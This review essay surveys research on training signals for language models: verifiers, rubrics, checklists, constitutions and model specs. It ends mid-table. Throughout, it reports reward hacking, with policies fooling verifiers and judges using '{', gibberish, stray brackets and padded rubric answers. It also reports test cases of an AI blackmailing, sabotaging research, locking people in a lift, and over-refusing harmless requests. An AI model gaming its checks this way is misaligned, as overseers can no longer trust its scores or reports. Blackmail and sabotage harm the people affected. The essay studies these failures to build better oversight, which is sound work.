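Policies can learn to exploit both reward models and written tests, but separate experiments can't show which is the better signal because they use different models and tasks. A direct comparison trains the same policy on the same questions and changes only the checker. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) does this for mathematics, using a checker to judge whether the policy's answer to each question matches a reference answer.

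The experiments used rule-based verifiers, which are hand-written matching programs, and model-based verifiers, which are language models that compare the two answers. They also used a hybrid verifier, which applies the rules first and has the language model check only the answers that the rules reject. The language model can accept a correct answer that the rules rejected, but it can also accept a wrong one.

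### Accuracy on fixed answers

Huang and colleagues collected 8,000 answers to problems from four maths datasets and had GPT-4o label each one right or wrong. Two people independently labelled a sample of 1,000 answers, and their labels closely matched GPT-4o's.

The researchers then tested three widely used rule-based verifiers on answers from a strong reasoning model. About 99% or more of the answers each verifier accepted were correct. But the simplest verifier, which mainly compares strings, accepted only 86% of the correct answers. The other two, which can interpret mathematical notation, accepted 92% and 93%. In one false negative, the model answered 45° and the reference answer was π/4.

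False negatives became more common as the policy got stronger, because stronger models solve harder problems with more complicated answers. On general-science questions, the three verifiers accepted 35%, 47% and 58% of the correct answers.

A small reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters accepted some of the correct answers that rule-based verifiers had rejected. On the DeepScaleR dataset, adding it to the best-known rule-based verifier raised the share of correct answers accepted from 93.5% to 96.8%. Precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, fell from 99.5% to 98.6%.

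Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned this small model on about 20,000 examples of good verification. It now accepted 62% of the correct answers that the rules had rejected, up from 49%. Of the answers it accepted, 73% were correct, up from 68%. On these figures, the fine-tuned model looked like the better verifier.

### Training against each verifier

Next, Huang and colleagues used the verifiers to train Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, without a KL penalty. With the original small model, the hybrid reached an average of 57.3 on six maths tests, compared with 55.0 for rules alone, but took 25.7% longer to train.

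The fine-tuned verifier did worse. After about 450 steps, the reward from this verifier rose sharply while GPT-4o's scores for the same policy fell. The policy had learned to output a single character such as "{", or a long stretch of gibberish, which the verifier accepted. The table shows the best score from each run. It includes a second hybrid based on general-verifier, a model of the same size that another group had fine-tuned to check answers.

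| Training data | Test | Before training | Rules only | Hybrid with Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned model | Hybrid with general-verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | Six maths tests | 41.0 | 55.0 | 55.6 | 57.0 |
| Skywork-OR1 | Six maths tests | 41.0 | 58.7 | 55.5 | 60.6 |
| WebInstruct-Verified | GPQA-Diamond (science) | 36.4 | 41.4 | 35.9 | 45.0 |

The 55.6 in the first row overstates how well the fine-tuned verifier worked, because that run later collapsed. But the last column is a reason not to blame fine-tuning in general, since general-verifier beat rules alone on all three datasets. The comparison with the original small model is also imperfect, because the fine-tuned version saw the question as well as the two answers, while the original saw only the answers.

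Huang and colleagues also tested the verifiers with 13 kinds of fake answer to 471 problems. Fine-tuning raised the small model's acceptance of empty symbols such as "{" from 24% to 30%. It lowered acceptance of gibberish from 21% to 11%, yet gibberish was one of the two tricks the policy later used. The original model was easy to fool in these tests but was not exploited during training, perhaps because the policy was too weak to discover how. Such tests can reveal weaknesses, but they seem to be a poor guide to which ones a policy will exploit in training.

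One model-based verifier, xVerify, was hard to fool both in the attacks and during training. It outputs only a verdict, whereas the others write out some reasoning first. When it was used in the hybrid, the training reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's, and the policy scored 21.7% on AIME 2024, a hard maths competition, compared with 20.4% for the best of the other runs on the same data. Huang and colleagues suggest that writing out reasoning makes a verifier easier to manipulate. An answer that begins with a claim that it is correct can lead the verifier's reasoning to the same conclusion. The xVerify model they trained with was twice the size of the others, but size probably doesn't explain its resistance, because a much smaller version also resisted the attacks.

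Leaving out the reasoning can't be enough by itself to make a verifier hard to fool. Ordinary reward models don't write out reasoning either, and Zhang, Huo and colleagues fooled a leading one with gibberish. xVerify has an easier job because it sees the reference answer, and it was tested only against ready-made tricks and in one training run, not against a dedicated search for inputs that fool it. The best choice of verifier also depends on how it will be used. Liu and colleagues report in their survey of reward models for reasoning that models that write out a critique typically do better at picking the best of several finished answers. In that setting the policy isn't learning from the verdicts, so it has less chance to learn how to fool the verifier.

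### Why false positives are worse

Training again pushes each answer up or down according to how it scores against its group's average. Suppose the policy writes eight answers to a question, four right and four wrong, and the checker gives 1 for each answer it accepts and 0 for the rest. The pushes are then as follows, before the full method rescales them:

| Checker | Average push on right answers | Average push on wrong answers | Difference |
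|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | +0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Rejects one right answer | +0.375 | −0.375 | 0.75 |
| Accepts one wrong answer | +0.375 | −0.375 | 0.75 |

Gupta and Joshi (2026) review 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and give the general formula for the difference in average reward between right and wrong answers: 1 minus the false positive rate minus the false negative rate. In a single step, both kinds of error therefore weaken the push towards right answers equally, without reversing it.

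Over many steps, training tends to multiply the false positives that a policy can repeat and remove the false negatives that it can avoid. If the accepted wrong answer is "{", training makes "{" more common, and the false positive rate rises because the same trick works on other questions. If the rejected right answer is 45°, training makes degrees less common, and the policy may learn to write π/4 instead. Gupta and Joshi cite a policy that started answering in Chinese because the checker rejected correct answers in English.

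Some false negatives can't be avoided. If the checker rejects every correct answer to a question, all eight answers get 0 and the policy learns nothing from that question. This wastes training data, which is consistent with the modest losses Huang and colleagues found with rules alone.

Controlled experiments support this account. Gupta and Joshi describe one in which a rule-based checker for arithmetic accepted any answer containing the word "python". The policy's true accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with an accurate checker. When a similar trigger worked only half the time, the policy didn't exploit it. Random errors, which a policy can't learn to trigger, did much less harm. In another study, Qwen2.5-7B trained with reversed rewards for 40% of the questions reached 72.0% on a maths test, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. A Llama model of similar size collapsed with 30%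 reversed, so this tolerance varies between models.

### Replacing the rules completely

In a hybrid, the rules still recognise most of the correct answers. Ackermann and colleagues took the rule for correctness out altogether. They trained two small policies on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, first with a rule-based reward and then with a language model as judge. The judge had 1.5 billion parameters, saw the correct answer and gave a score from 1 to 5. The smaller policy started at 3.0% accuracy and the larger one at 37.5%. Afterwards their accuracy was:

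| Policy | Protection against reward hacking | Rule-based reward | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | None | 52.1% | 20.7% |
| 0.5 billion parameters | KL penalty | 44.2% | 24.2% |
| 0.5 billion parameters | Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 41.0% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | None | 72.9% | 1.9% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | KL penalty | 72.4% | 55.5% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | Gradient regularisation | 75.7% | 67.8% |

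Without protection, training against the judge left the larger policy almost unable to solve the problems. The policies exploited the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. Protection narrowed but did not close the gap with rule-based training. GSM8K gives a judge little room to improve on a rule, because the answers are whole numbers and a matching program rarely rejects a correct one. The judge was also small, and Ackermann and colleagues found that stronger judges gave better results.

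The Chinese company DeepSeek had already chosen rules for R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025. According to *AUTORULE* (Wang and Xiong, 2025), DeepSeek rewarded R1 for correct answers and proper formatting, and avoided neural rewards to reduce reward hacking. This is a developer's reason for a design choice, so it is weaker evidence for using rules than the GSM8K results. It also applies mainly to subjects such as maths and programming, where a program can check the answer.

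### When rules accept wrong answers

The rules in Huang and colleagues' experiments were safe because they compared final answers with a reference, which a wrong answer rarely matches. Other rules check something that is easier to fake, as the agents that cheated on programming tests showed. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark where the policy had to find a general rule, but the checker tested only whether its output gave the right label for each example. The trained models often just listed the labels, in one case on up to 74% of the hard problems. Even answer-matching programs for maths can have exploitable errors, and one accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more.

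Learned judges can also err towards rejection. One maths reward model accepted only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39% of right ones. Gupta and Joshi conclude that which way a checker errs depends on what it tests and who built it, and that the harm depends largely on whether the policy can find and repeat a false positive. In one experiment, incomplete programming tests raised the training reward by about 8 points but hardly changed accuracy on new problems, and the false positives didn't spread over 800 steps.

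Besides wasting data, false negatives can teach a model to abstain. *TruthRL* (2025) trains models to answer factual questions truthfully, with the option of abstaining. With a rule-based verifier, the model abstained on the vast majority of questions and scored −3.6 on truthfulness. With a language model as verifier, it scored 37.2.

Suppose, for example, that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and abstaining earns nothing. A model that is right 70% of the time should answer, because it earns 0.4 points on average. But if the checker rejects half of its right answers, answering loses 0.3 points on average, and the model does best by always abstaining. The model can easily repeat that response, so the false negatives can steer it into bad behaviour here.

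### Written rules that a language model applies

Some written rules, such as one against judgmental refusals, need a language model as executor. OpenAI's method for these, described by Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, has four steps:

1. Developers write short statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "uses judgmental language".
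2. A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true.
3. A formula multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. The weights come from fitting the formula to artificial examples, ranked according to the developers' rules.
4. Training adds this total to the score from a reward model that learned only about helpfulness.

For a request that the chatbot should refuse, the reward model might give 3 points for complying, 1.5 for a judgmental refusal and 1 for a polite one. If refusing has a weight of 4 and judgmental language a weight of −1, the totals become 3, 4.5 and 5, so the polite refusal scores highest. Despite the method's name, its reward is partly learned, because its weights were fitted and a trained model applies the statements. A person specified only the statements and their ranking.

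OpenAI measured the results with a score that combines safety and usefulness, so refusing harmless requests lowers it. The model trained with written rules scored 97.1, and the one trained on human safety judgements scored 91.7. A model trained only for helpfulness scored 95.8, just 1.3 points below the model trained with rules. The human-feedback model was about as safe as the one trained with rules, but it refused many more harmless requests. Unclear instructions to annotators may have contributed. In one experiment, some annotators preferred answers that gave a US suicide hotline number, which wouldn't help people elsewhere.

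The choice of grading model also mattered. On examples labelled by the researchers, the largest model judged the statements correctly 94% of the time and the smallest 44%, which is worse than random guessing.

Wang and Xiong's method, AutoRule, learns its rules from data too. A reasoning model generates explanations of why people or an AI judge preferred one answer in a pair to the other. It then extracts general rules in plain language from these explanations and merges the duplicates. During training, a smaller language model checks whether each answer satisfies each rule, and AutoRule adds the share of rules satisfied to the score from an ordinary reward model.

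All the policies compared started from the same 8-billion-parameter model and used the same reward model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of following general instructions, the policy trained with AutoRule won 21.6% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo after a correction for length. The policy with ordinary training won 15.1%, and the one trained with settings chosen to keep answers short won 16.8%.

Wang and Xiong also trained for twice as long to look for reward hacking. On questions like those in the training data, performance under ordinary training declined after about 50 steps, while AutoRule's held steady. The length-controlled baseline also held steady without written rules, so rules weren't necessary to prevent the decline. On AlpacaEval, AutoRule finished about 5 points ahead of that baseline, but these repeated checks used only 128 questions each, so chance could account for much of the gap.

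The researchers also instructed AutoRule's judge to accept only concise answers and rescaled the rule score to match the reward model's. In variants without one or both of these features, the win rate dropped to 14.5% and 16.5%, no better than the length-controlled baseline. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from penalising long answers and giving the rules enough weight.

### Checklists against reward models

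OpenAI and AutoRule both add rules to a reward model. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun et al., 2025) compares rules and reward models as alternatives. A language model wrote a separate checklist for each of 130,000 user instructions, with questions such as whether the text contains three commas. A 72-billion-parameter model scored each answer on every item, and a program also checked the items that code can verify exactly.

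They used the scores to choose the better answer in each pair, then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on those choices. For comparison, they let two leading reward models make the choices, and then the same 72-billion-parameter judge without a checklist:

| Source of the choices | IFEval, strict | IFEval, lenient | InFoBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 72.5 | 75.0 | 78.1 |
| Skywork reward model | 68.0 | 75.8 | 82.0 |
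| ArmoRM reward model | 70.2 | 73.8 | 83.5 |
| Judge without a checklist | 68.9 | 73.0 | 76.1 |
| Judge with a checklist | 72.6 | 77.3 | 84.1 |

IFEval tests precise instructions about format, and InFoBench tests more open-ended ones. The last two rows are the most informative because they use the same judge. Training on that judge's choices made the policy worse on all three measures without a checklist, but improved it or left it unchanged when the judge used one. Checklists' advantage over reward models is less general than the paper's title suggests, since training with Skywork beat checklists by a large margin on AlpacaEval. Checklists may suit IFEval and InFoBench particularly well because those tests also break an instruction into separate requirements.

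The checklist judge is less accurate than specialised reward models on a standard test of fixed answers, yet training with it often produced better policies. The policy learned from pairs of answers collected in advance, so it couldn't keep generating new answers and learn from the ones the judge overrated. Even so, early versions sometimes wrote an overview of the requested text instead of the text itself. To address this, the researchers added a maximum-weight item to every checklist asking whether the answer addressed the request directly and in a suitable tone.

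### Hacking the judge and hacking the rubric

A rubric works like a weighted checklist, and it can also contain faults to avoid. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use this formula:

reward = (weights of the merits present + weights of the faults avoided) / sum of all weights

Suppose a medical rubric gives 5 points for naming a dangerous drug interaction, 3 for advising the patient to see a doctor and 2 for not recommending an unsafe dose. An answer that names the interaction and avoids the unsafe dose gets 7/10. Adding a stock sentence about seeing a doctor raises the score to 10/10, even if the rest of the answer is full of errors that the rubric doesn't mention.

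A policy can exploit this reward by getting the judge to credit a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, or by meeting the criteria in a way that makes the answer worse. Mahmoud and colleagues separated these two exploits by training the same policy with a weak judge and a strong one, then regrading its answers with a panel of three frontier models.

The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, mostly erred by giving credit it should have withheld. On medical answers, it had a false positive rate of 10.3% and a false negative rate of 6.8%. Over training, the share of its newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65%. Often the answer met only part of a criterion, or implied something it was supposed to state. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the policy improved until step 200, then lost a quarter of that gain by step 450.

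With the stronger judge, the share of new credits that were wrong stayed between 15% and 21%, and the HealthBench score kept rising until the end of training. The stronger judge made much the same kinds of mistakes as the weak one, but about a seventh as many.

The stronger judge didn't prevent the second kind of hacking. When the panel compared answers using the rubric, it preferred the trained policy to the original model on 85.8% of medical questions. When the same models compared answers without a rubric, they preferred the original on 78.4%. They rated the trained policy's answers as more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

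The rubrics may explain this, because about 90% of their weight was for things an answer should contain. Listing the facts that belong in an answer is easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. Mahmoud and colleagues note that this evidence is only correlational, and they trained each policy once. Their experiments also compare judges with each other, so the results can't show whether a learned reward model would have done better on the same questions.

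Real judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell when hacking starts. So Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a judge known biases and watched for when the policy found them. Gupta and Joshi report that the policy exploited six of the eight biases, after 68 to 478 steps, and never exploited the other two. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a sign of hacking that doesn't require planted biases, a growing gap between the training judge's scores and a stronger judge's. A constant gap could just mean that one judge gives higher scores.

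*Rubric Dropout* also proposes a defence that randomly leaves out some criteria at each training step, so the policy never optimises the same rubric twice. This might make individual criteria harder to exploit, but it can't penalise a fault that no criterion mentions. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead looks for defects in the rubric and repairs them before training starts. Gupta and Joshi describe a result that suggests better rubrics help. A policy trained on rubrics written using reference answers scored 35.9 on HealthBench, compared with 32.0 for a policy trained on rubrics written without them.

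## When principles are written in plain language, what is the model trained on?

Besides rubrics for single questions, developers write principles for all of a chatbot's conversations, such as avoiding harm and respecting privacy. A language model usually has to judge whether an answer follows these principles, and developers need a way to train on its judgements. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath et al., 2022), from Anthropic, trained a model on such judgements using about ten principles and no human labels of harmful answers.

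### From principles to a reward model

The method starts with a chatbot that has learned only to be helpful, and therefore tends to comply with harmful requests. The first stage produces better example answers:

1. Ask the chatbot for something harmful, such as help with hacking into a neighbour's wifi. It recommends an app.
2. Ask it to criticise its answer according to one of the principles. It writes that hacking the network would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal.
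3. Ask it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content. It now advises against hacking. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with other principles, chosen at random.
4. Train a language model on the final versions.

The second stage produces a reward:

5. The model from step 4 writes two answers to each harmful prompt.
6. A language model reads both answers and one of the principles, then judges which answer fits the principle better.
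7. The developers mix these judgements with people's choices about helpfulness and fit a reward model to all of them.
8. Reinforcement learning trains the policy to get high scores from the reward model.

The written principles become a learned signal at step 7, which Bai and colleagues describe as distilling a language model's interpretations of the principles into a reward model. During reinforcement learning, the policy gets only the reward model's score, and nothing checks that score against the principles. The constraint on the policy is therefore learned, even though a person specified the rules, and the reward model can make the same extrapolation errors as one fitted to human choices.

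*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains that the judgements in step 6 are probabilities. If the judging model assigns 80% probability to answer A and 20% to answer B, the Bradley–Terry formula fits best when A scores ln 4, or about 1.4 points, above B.

This also determines what happens when principles conflict. Suppose a principle about helpfulness makes the judge favour response A over response B with 90% probability, and a principle about caution makes it favour A with only 30%. If each principle comes up equally often, then over many similar pairs the reward model learns to prefer A with a probability of about 60%, which means scoring it about 0.4 points above B. That compromise results from how often each principle came up and how confident the judge was, not from anyone's decision about how to weigh the two. Still, Kundu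 and colleagues note that in earlier work, drawing principles at random made the reward model more robust than using one principle for every label.

Crowdworkers preferred the resulting chatbot to one trained on human labels of harm, perhaps partly because what people were asked to reward had changed. The human labels had favoured evasive answers, but the crowdworkers who compared the finished chatbots were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers.

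### Training a model to reason from the text

Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2024, trains a model to recall a written policy and reason from it before answering. To create the training examples, the developers put the policy in the prompt and have a model work out which parts apply. A second model, also given the policy, selects the good examples. The developers then delete the policy from the prompts and train on the reasoning and the answers, so the model has to recall the relevant rules. Reinforcement learning follows, using a judge that can read the policy.

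In the wifi example, Constitutional AI teaches the model to give an answer like the rewritten one. Deliberative alignment also teaches it to state that the policy forbids helping people break into networks and to refuse for that reason, so the model learns to apply the rule. But the model's version of the policy is still stored in learned weights, and the model could recall a rule incorrectly or apply it badly to a new case. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the technique as helpful but not a complete solution, because a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons.

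A model that has memorised one policy also needs more training when the policy changes. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) tries to avoid this by pairing each training prompt with a randomly chosen constitution. The model practises drafting an answer, checking it against the principles it is given, and revising it. Users can then supply new principles in the prompt. The principles stay in written form until use, but the model's interpretation of them is still learned.

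### How often judges disagree

The same text can lead to opposite decisions. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 operated a lift under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids harming people or letting them come to harm through inaction. When a couple wanted to go to the lobby during a lockdown for a deadly virus, GPT-4 locked them in the lift to keep them safe. It later let them out, reasoning that keeping them there risked doing more harm than good.

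He and colleagues then measured this kind of ambiguity. They had five language models, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, judge whether the answers in 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied with each of 56 rules from the constitution Anthropic published in 2023. For 20 of the rules, the models disagreed in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, one about recognising a right to equality and one about desiring only humanity's benefit, they disagreed in more than 85%.

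Unanimity among five judges is a demanding standard. If each judge independently departed from a shared verdict 13% of the time, the five would fail to be unanimous in half of the conversations. For them to fail in 85%, each would have to depart about 32% of the time, which is high for a yes-or-no question, where guessing would give 50%.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from how He and colleagues adapted the rules. The original rules ask the judge to compare two answers, for example on which better supports equality, but the adapted rules are requirements that every answer must meet. If an answer is a soup recipe, one judge might fail it for not recognising a right to equality, while another might pass it because the rule seems irrelevant. The judge in Constitutional AI only has to compare two answers, so these figures don't measure how noisy its labels are. They are more relevant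 to developers who use principles as pass-or-fail tests.

All five judges tended to read the rules broadly, but how strongly they did so depended on the model and the rule. He and colleagues conclude that developers could train quite different chatbots on the same constitution if they used different models to apply it.

### Fixing the reading or the wording

Courts limit ambiguity partly by following agreed methods of interpretation, and He and colleagues tried the same with language models. They chose the five rules that had divided the judges most and tested them on 5,000 conversations. The judges worked first without guidance and then with each of 12 methods adapted from law. One method was to read the rule narrowly, by its words, and another was to read it broadly, by its purpose.

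Judges disagreed the most, or nearly the most, when they had no method. Methods helped more with some rules than with others. Many improved agreement on the rule about making few assumptions about the user, but only a few improved agreement on the rule about humanity's benefit.

The researchers also tried rewriting rules. This time a single model judged each conversation 12 times, once with each method, and another model proposed new wordings that would bring the 12 verdicts together. They measured disagreement by entropy, which is 0 when all the verdicts match and 1 when they split evenly. One dissenting verdict out of 12 gives 0.41. These are the averages for the five rules they rewrote, again over 5,000 conversations:

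| Original requirement | Rewritten requirement | Disagreement before | Disagreement after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Don't promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect privacy, property and other rights | Don't infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Contain nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimise threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
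| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

The first three revisions turn a duty into a ban. The soup recipe doesn't oppose torture, so it arguably breaks the original rule, but it clearly satisfies the new one. The change settles many disputed cases, but an answer about torture that takes no position would now pass too. Most of the seven people who compared the wordings saw no substantial change in meaning, which is surprising for this rule.

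Low disagreement also doesn't show that a rule is good, since a rule that every answer passes would score 0. The last two revisions still sound vague, so their low scores may only mean that the model gave the same verdict on nearly every ordinary conversation. One version of the method penalised large edits by counting changed characters, but adding "not" changes very few characters and can reverse a rule's meaning. He and colleagues acknowledge that rewriting does not guarantee a match with what the rule's author intended. Since one model produced all 12 verdicts, the results don't show that different models would agree about the new wording.

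Rewriting a single rule can't settle a conflict between two rules. In *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between principles. They found thousands of cases where the written guidelines contradicted themselves or allowed several readings. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI resolved the conflicts in noticeably different ways.

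*Self-CTRL* (2026) trains a model's stated principles and its behaviour to match. Several language models act as jurors. They may disagree about a vague principle, such as aiming to be good and respectful, but should not disagree about a precise one. The match between principles and behaviour improved even for kinds of request left out of training. But a model could also improve the match by stating worse principles, so a separate check is needed on whether the principles are acceptable.

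### One general principle or many specific ones

If every rule needs interpreting, a very short constitution might work as well as a long one. Kundu and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 175-billion-parameter reward models. They trained one on specific principles against five traits, including stated desires for power and self-preservation, and another on a single idea, roughly "do what's best for humanity".

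They then tested the reward models on multiple-choice questions about such traits. One question asked whether the chatbot would say it should shape politics and the economy to serve its own goals, and the harmless answer was "no". Reward models using the general principle did slightly worse on these questions than those using the specific ones, but they detected ordinary harmful answers better than a reward model trained on human feedback about helpfulness and harm. Only the largest models generalised well from the single principle.

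Kundu and colleagues trained a chatbot against the general reward model. Crowdworkers rated it almost as helpful and harmless as one trained with ordinary Constitutional AI, and it expressed much less desire for power. Specific principles still gave finer control over particular harms.

These results cover what chatbots said in 2023, and a chatbot that denies wanting power might still seize it when acting as an agent. The experiment is more useful as evidence about short rules. Ten words can't contain a theory of what is best for humanity, so most of the content must have come from the model that applied them. Kundu and colleagues consider this a significant drawback because it leaves important value questions to an opaque model. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) makes a comparison with the American Constitution, which is only four pages long but has needed an enormous amount of interpretation.

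### Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec

Both companies now publish long documents about how their models should behave. Anthropic's new constitution, released in January 2026, is about 20,000 words long, according to Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026). Anthropic's staff use it in both supervised and reinforcement learning. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that this includes creating training data and ranking answers.

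*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that clear rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot, and make it harder to manipulate a model into behaving badly. But rules can't anticipate every situation, and following them rigidly can defeat their purpose. Anthropic therefore generally prefers to explain the relevant considerations and train the model to weigh them, as an employer would trust an experienced professional to do.

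The other reason is generalisation. Askell and colleagues imagine a model trained always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when this doesn't help the person. The model might learn, more generally, to protect itself before meeting anyone's needs. They expect a few well-explained rules combined with good judgement to generalise better than rules imposed without explanation.

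They keep fixed prohibitions for a small number of cases, such as helping to make biological weapons. They think rules make most sense when mistakes would be very harmful, when the model's judgement may not be reliable enough, or when allowing exceptions would give people a reason to try to manipulate the model with clever arguments for one.

OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on explicit rules. Users and developers can override its defaults but not its hard rules, which mostly cover serious dangers and illegal acts. If a user asks for insulting jokes about himself, for example, the request overrides the default against abuse. The document also includes borderline examples with good and bad answers, which should narrow the range of interpretations.

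According to OpenAI, even a highly intelligent model couldn't work everything out from an instruction to be helpful and safe. Intelligence can replace detailed rules in mathematics, where answers are right or wrong, but it doesn't determine how to trade one value against another. The company therefore argues that ambiguity becomes a bigger problem as models become more capable. Written rules also let outsiders tell whether a surprising answer is a mistake or a deliberate choice, and give them something specific to criticise.

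Anthropic wrote its constitution primarily for the model, while OpenAI wrote its Model Spec mainly for people. OpenAI treats benefiting humanity as its own goal and doesn't want its models to pursue that goal independently, so it would presumably reject the single principle that Kundu and colleagues tested.

Anthropic and OpenAI differ in emphasis, since Anthropic keeps some rules and OpenAI accepts that explicit rules can't cover everything. The trained models may differ less than the documents do. Barak (2026), in *Thoughts on Claude’s Constitution*, tried the same prompts on ChatGPT and Claude and found the responses more similar than different. But the comparison was informal, and Zhang and colleagues did find differences using requests designed to force hard choices.

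### Objections to each approach

Barak works on alignment at OpenAI but was giving his personal view. He thinks Anthropic's list of the advantages of rules leaves out one of the most important, which is that people can debate a rule, decide on it and then all follow it, including those who disagreed. He doesn't want models to replace such decisions with their own ethical conclusions, but he thinks they should use common sense, as human judges do, to interpret the rules in situations nobody foresaw.

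This is a strong argument for having rules that people can vote on or revise. It is a weaker argument that models will follow what people decided, because agreeing on a sentence doesn't settle how a language model will read it, as He and colleagues found with judges that all had the same sentences. Barak's proposal therefore needs precise wording, worked examples or an agreed method of interpretation, as well as a fair procedure. Anthropic's approach needs even more trust in the model's reading because it leaves more for the model to decide.

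Some critics want Anthropic's constitution to be more precise without giving up its general approach. *Three ways to make Claude's constitution better* accepts that many of the document's contradictions are deliberate but calls others unnecessary, and warns that these could make the model generalise badly. A commenter replied that the constitution is a bet that trying to cover every edge case is bound to fail. That justifies leaving some cases open, but not keeping a contradiction that Anthropic could remove by rewriting a sentence.

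OpenAI has faced the opposite criticism. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* argues that an approach based purely on rules will fail once models are capable enough, and that rules with equal authority can conflict. OpenAI partly answers this in its 2026 account. It calls for guidance on resolving conflicts between rules, and expects reliability to depend increasingly on broader skills, such as expressing uncertainty well and avoiding unpleasant surprises. Experiments are needed to show whether a model that learned mostly from rules would acquire those skills.

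### Does training on reasons generalise better?

Anthropic has tested part of its claim about explanations. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, used fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent can reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did something of this kind in 22% of tests. The researchers trained it further on different sets of examples, whose size they measured in tokens, or short pieces of text:

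| Training examples | Size | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour and ethical reasoning | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same kind, in a larger set | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The most informative comparison is between the second and third rows. The agent behaves well in both sets, so behaviour alone can't explain the gap. To get the better examples, the researchers added prompt instructions encouraging the model to discuss its values, then deleted those instructions before training, much as deliberative alignment deletes the policy.

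The last row is better evidence of generalisation because a person faces the dilemma in those examples and the model only gives advice, whereas in the tests the model has to act. In a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour, training on advice also gave better results than training on similar dilemmas.

The advice format wasn't enough by itself. When the researchers skipped a final step, in which a model rewrote each piece of advice to fit the constitution more closely, the rate of harmful choices was 19%. Rewriting could improve an answer in many ways, so this result supports using good examples in general, not only examples that give reasons.

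Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems behaving well, before the usual chatbot training. This cut the rate of blackmail in one experiment from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Unlike the work described above, *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) compares the same rules with and without reasons. It uses three constitutions. One gives no reasons for its rules, another presents them as binding because the constitution assigns them, and the third derives them from a broader value. Behaviour differed only slightly between the three, both before and after further training that rewarded breaking the rules.

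The two results are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues put the reasoning into the example answers, while Khursheed and colleagues changed the reasons in the constitution and trained all three versions on examples that reasoned about the rules. An explanation in the constitution may add little if the examples already show the model applying it. The broader value was also an odd choice, since American interests are not an obvious reason to be honest. The experiment used one small model and one training run per constitution, so it can't rule out that better reasons would help.

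Training on documents about intended behaviour, often called alignment midtraining, has had mixed results elsewhere. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) found that it could improve later training in favourable conditions but generalised inconsistently to behaviour the researchers hadn't demonstrated. A small amount of conflicting data later in training could override the motivation the model had learned. Most of those experiments used one fairly simple setting and a single training run for each condition. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* examined similar training, and Khursheed and colleagues cite it as evidence that some of the effects disappear with later training for capabilities.

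Broad improvements also don't seem to require training on documents. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and saw improvements on dozens of tests, including some in areas the training didn't cover. The improvements persisted under adversarial pressure.

Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating. They say developers would also have to find a way to make those rewards consistent with the constitution.

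## Which kind of signal is easier to audit?

OpenAI wants outsiders to be able to criticise its Model Spec, and publishing the text makes that possible. But a person can read every sentence of a rule and still not know which answers it will reward. An auditor also needs to predict the signal's verdict on a new case, find its errors, and change one part without disturbing the rest. How well this works depends on the signal:

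| Signal | Can a person read it? | Can they predict a new verdict? | How can they find errors? | Can they change one part? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equation | Yes, with some training | Yes, by calculation | Compare it with measurements | Yes, one term at a time |
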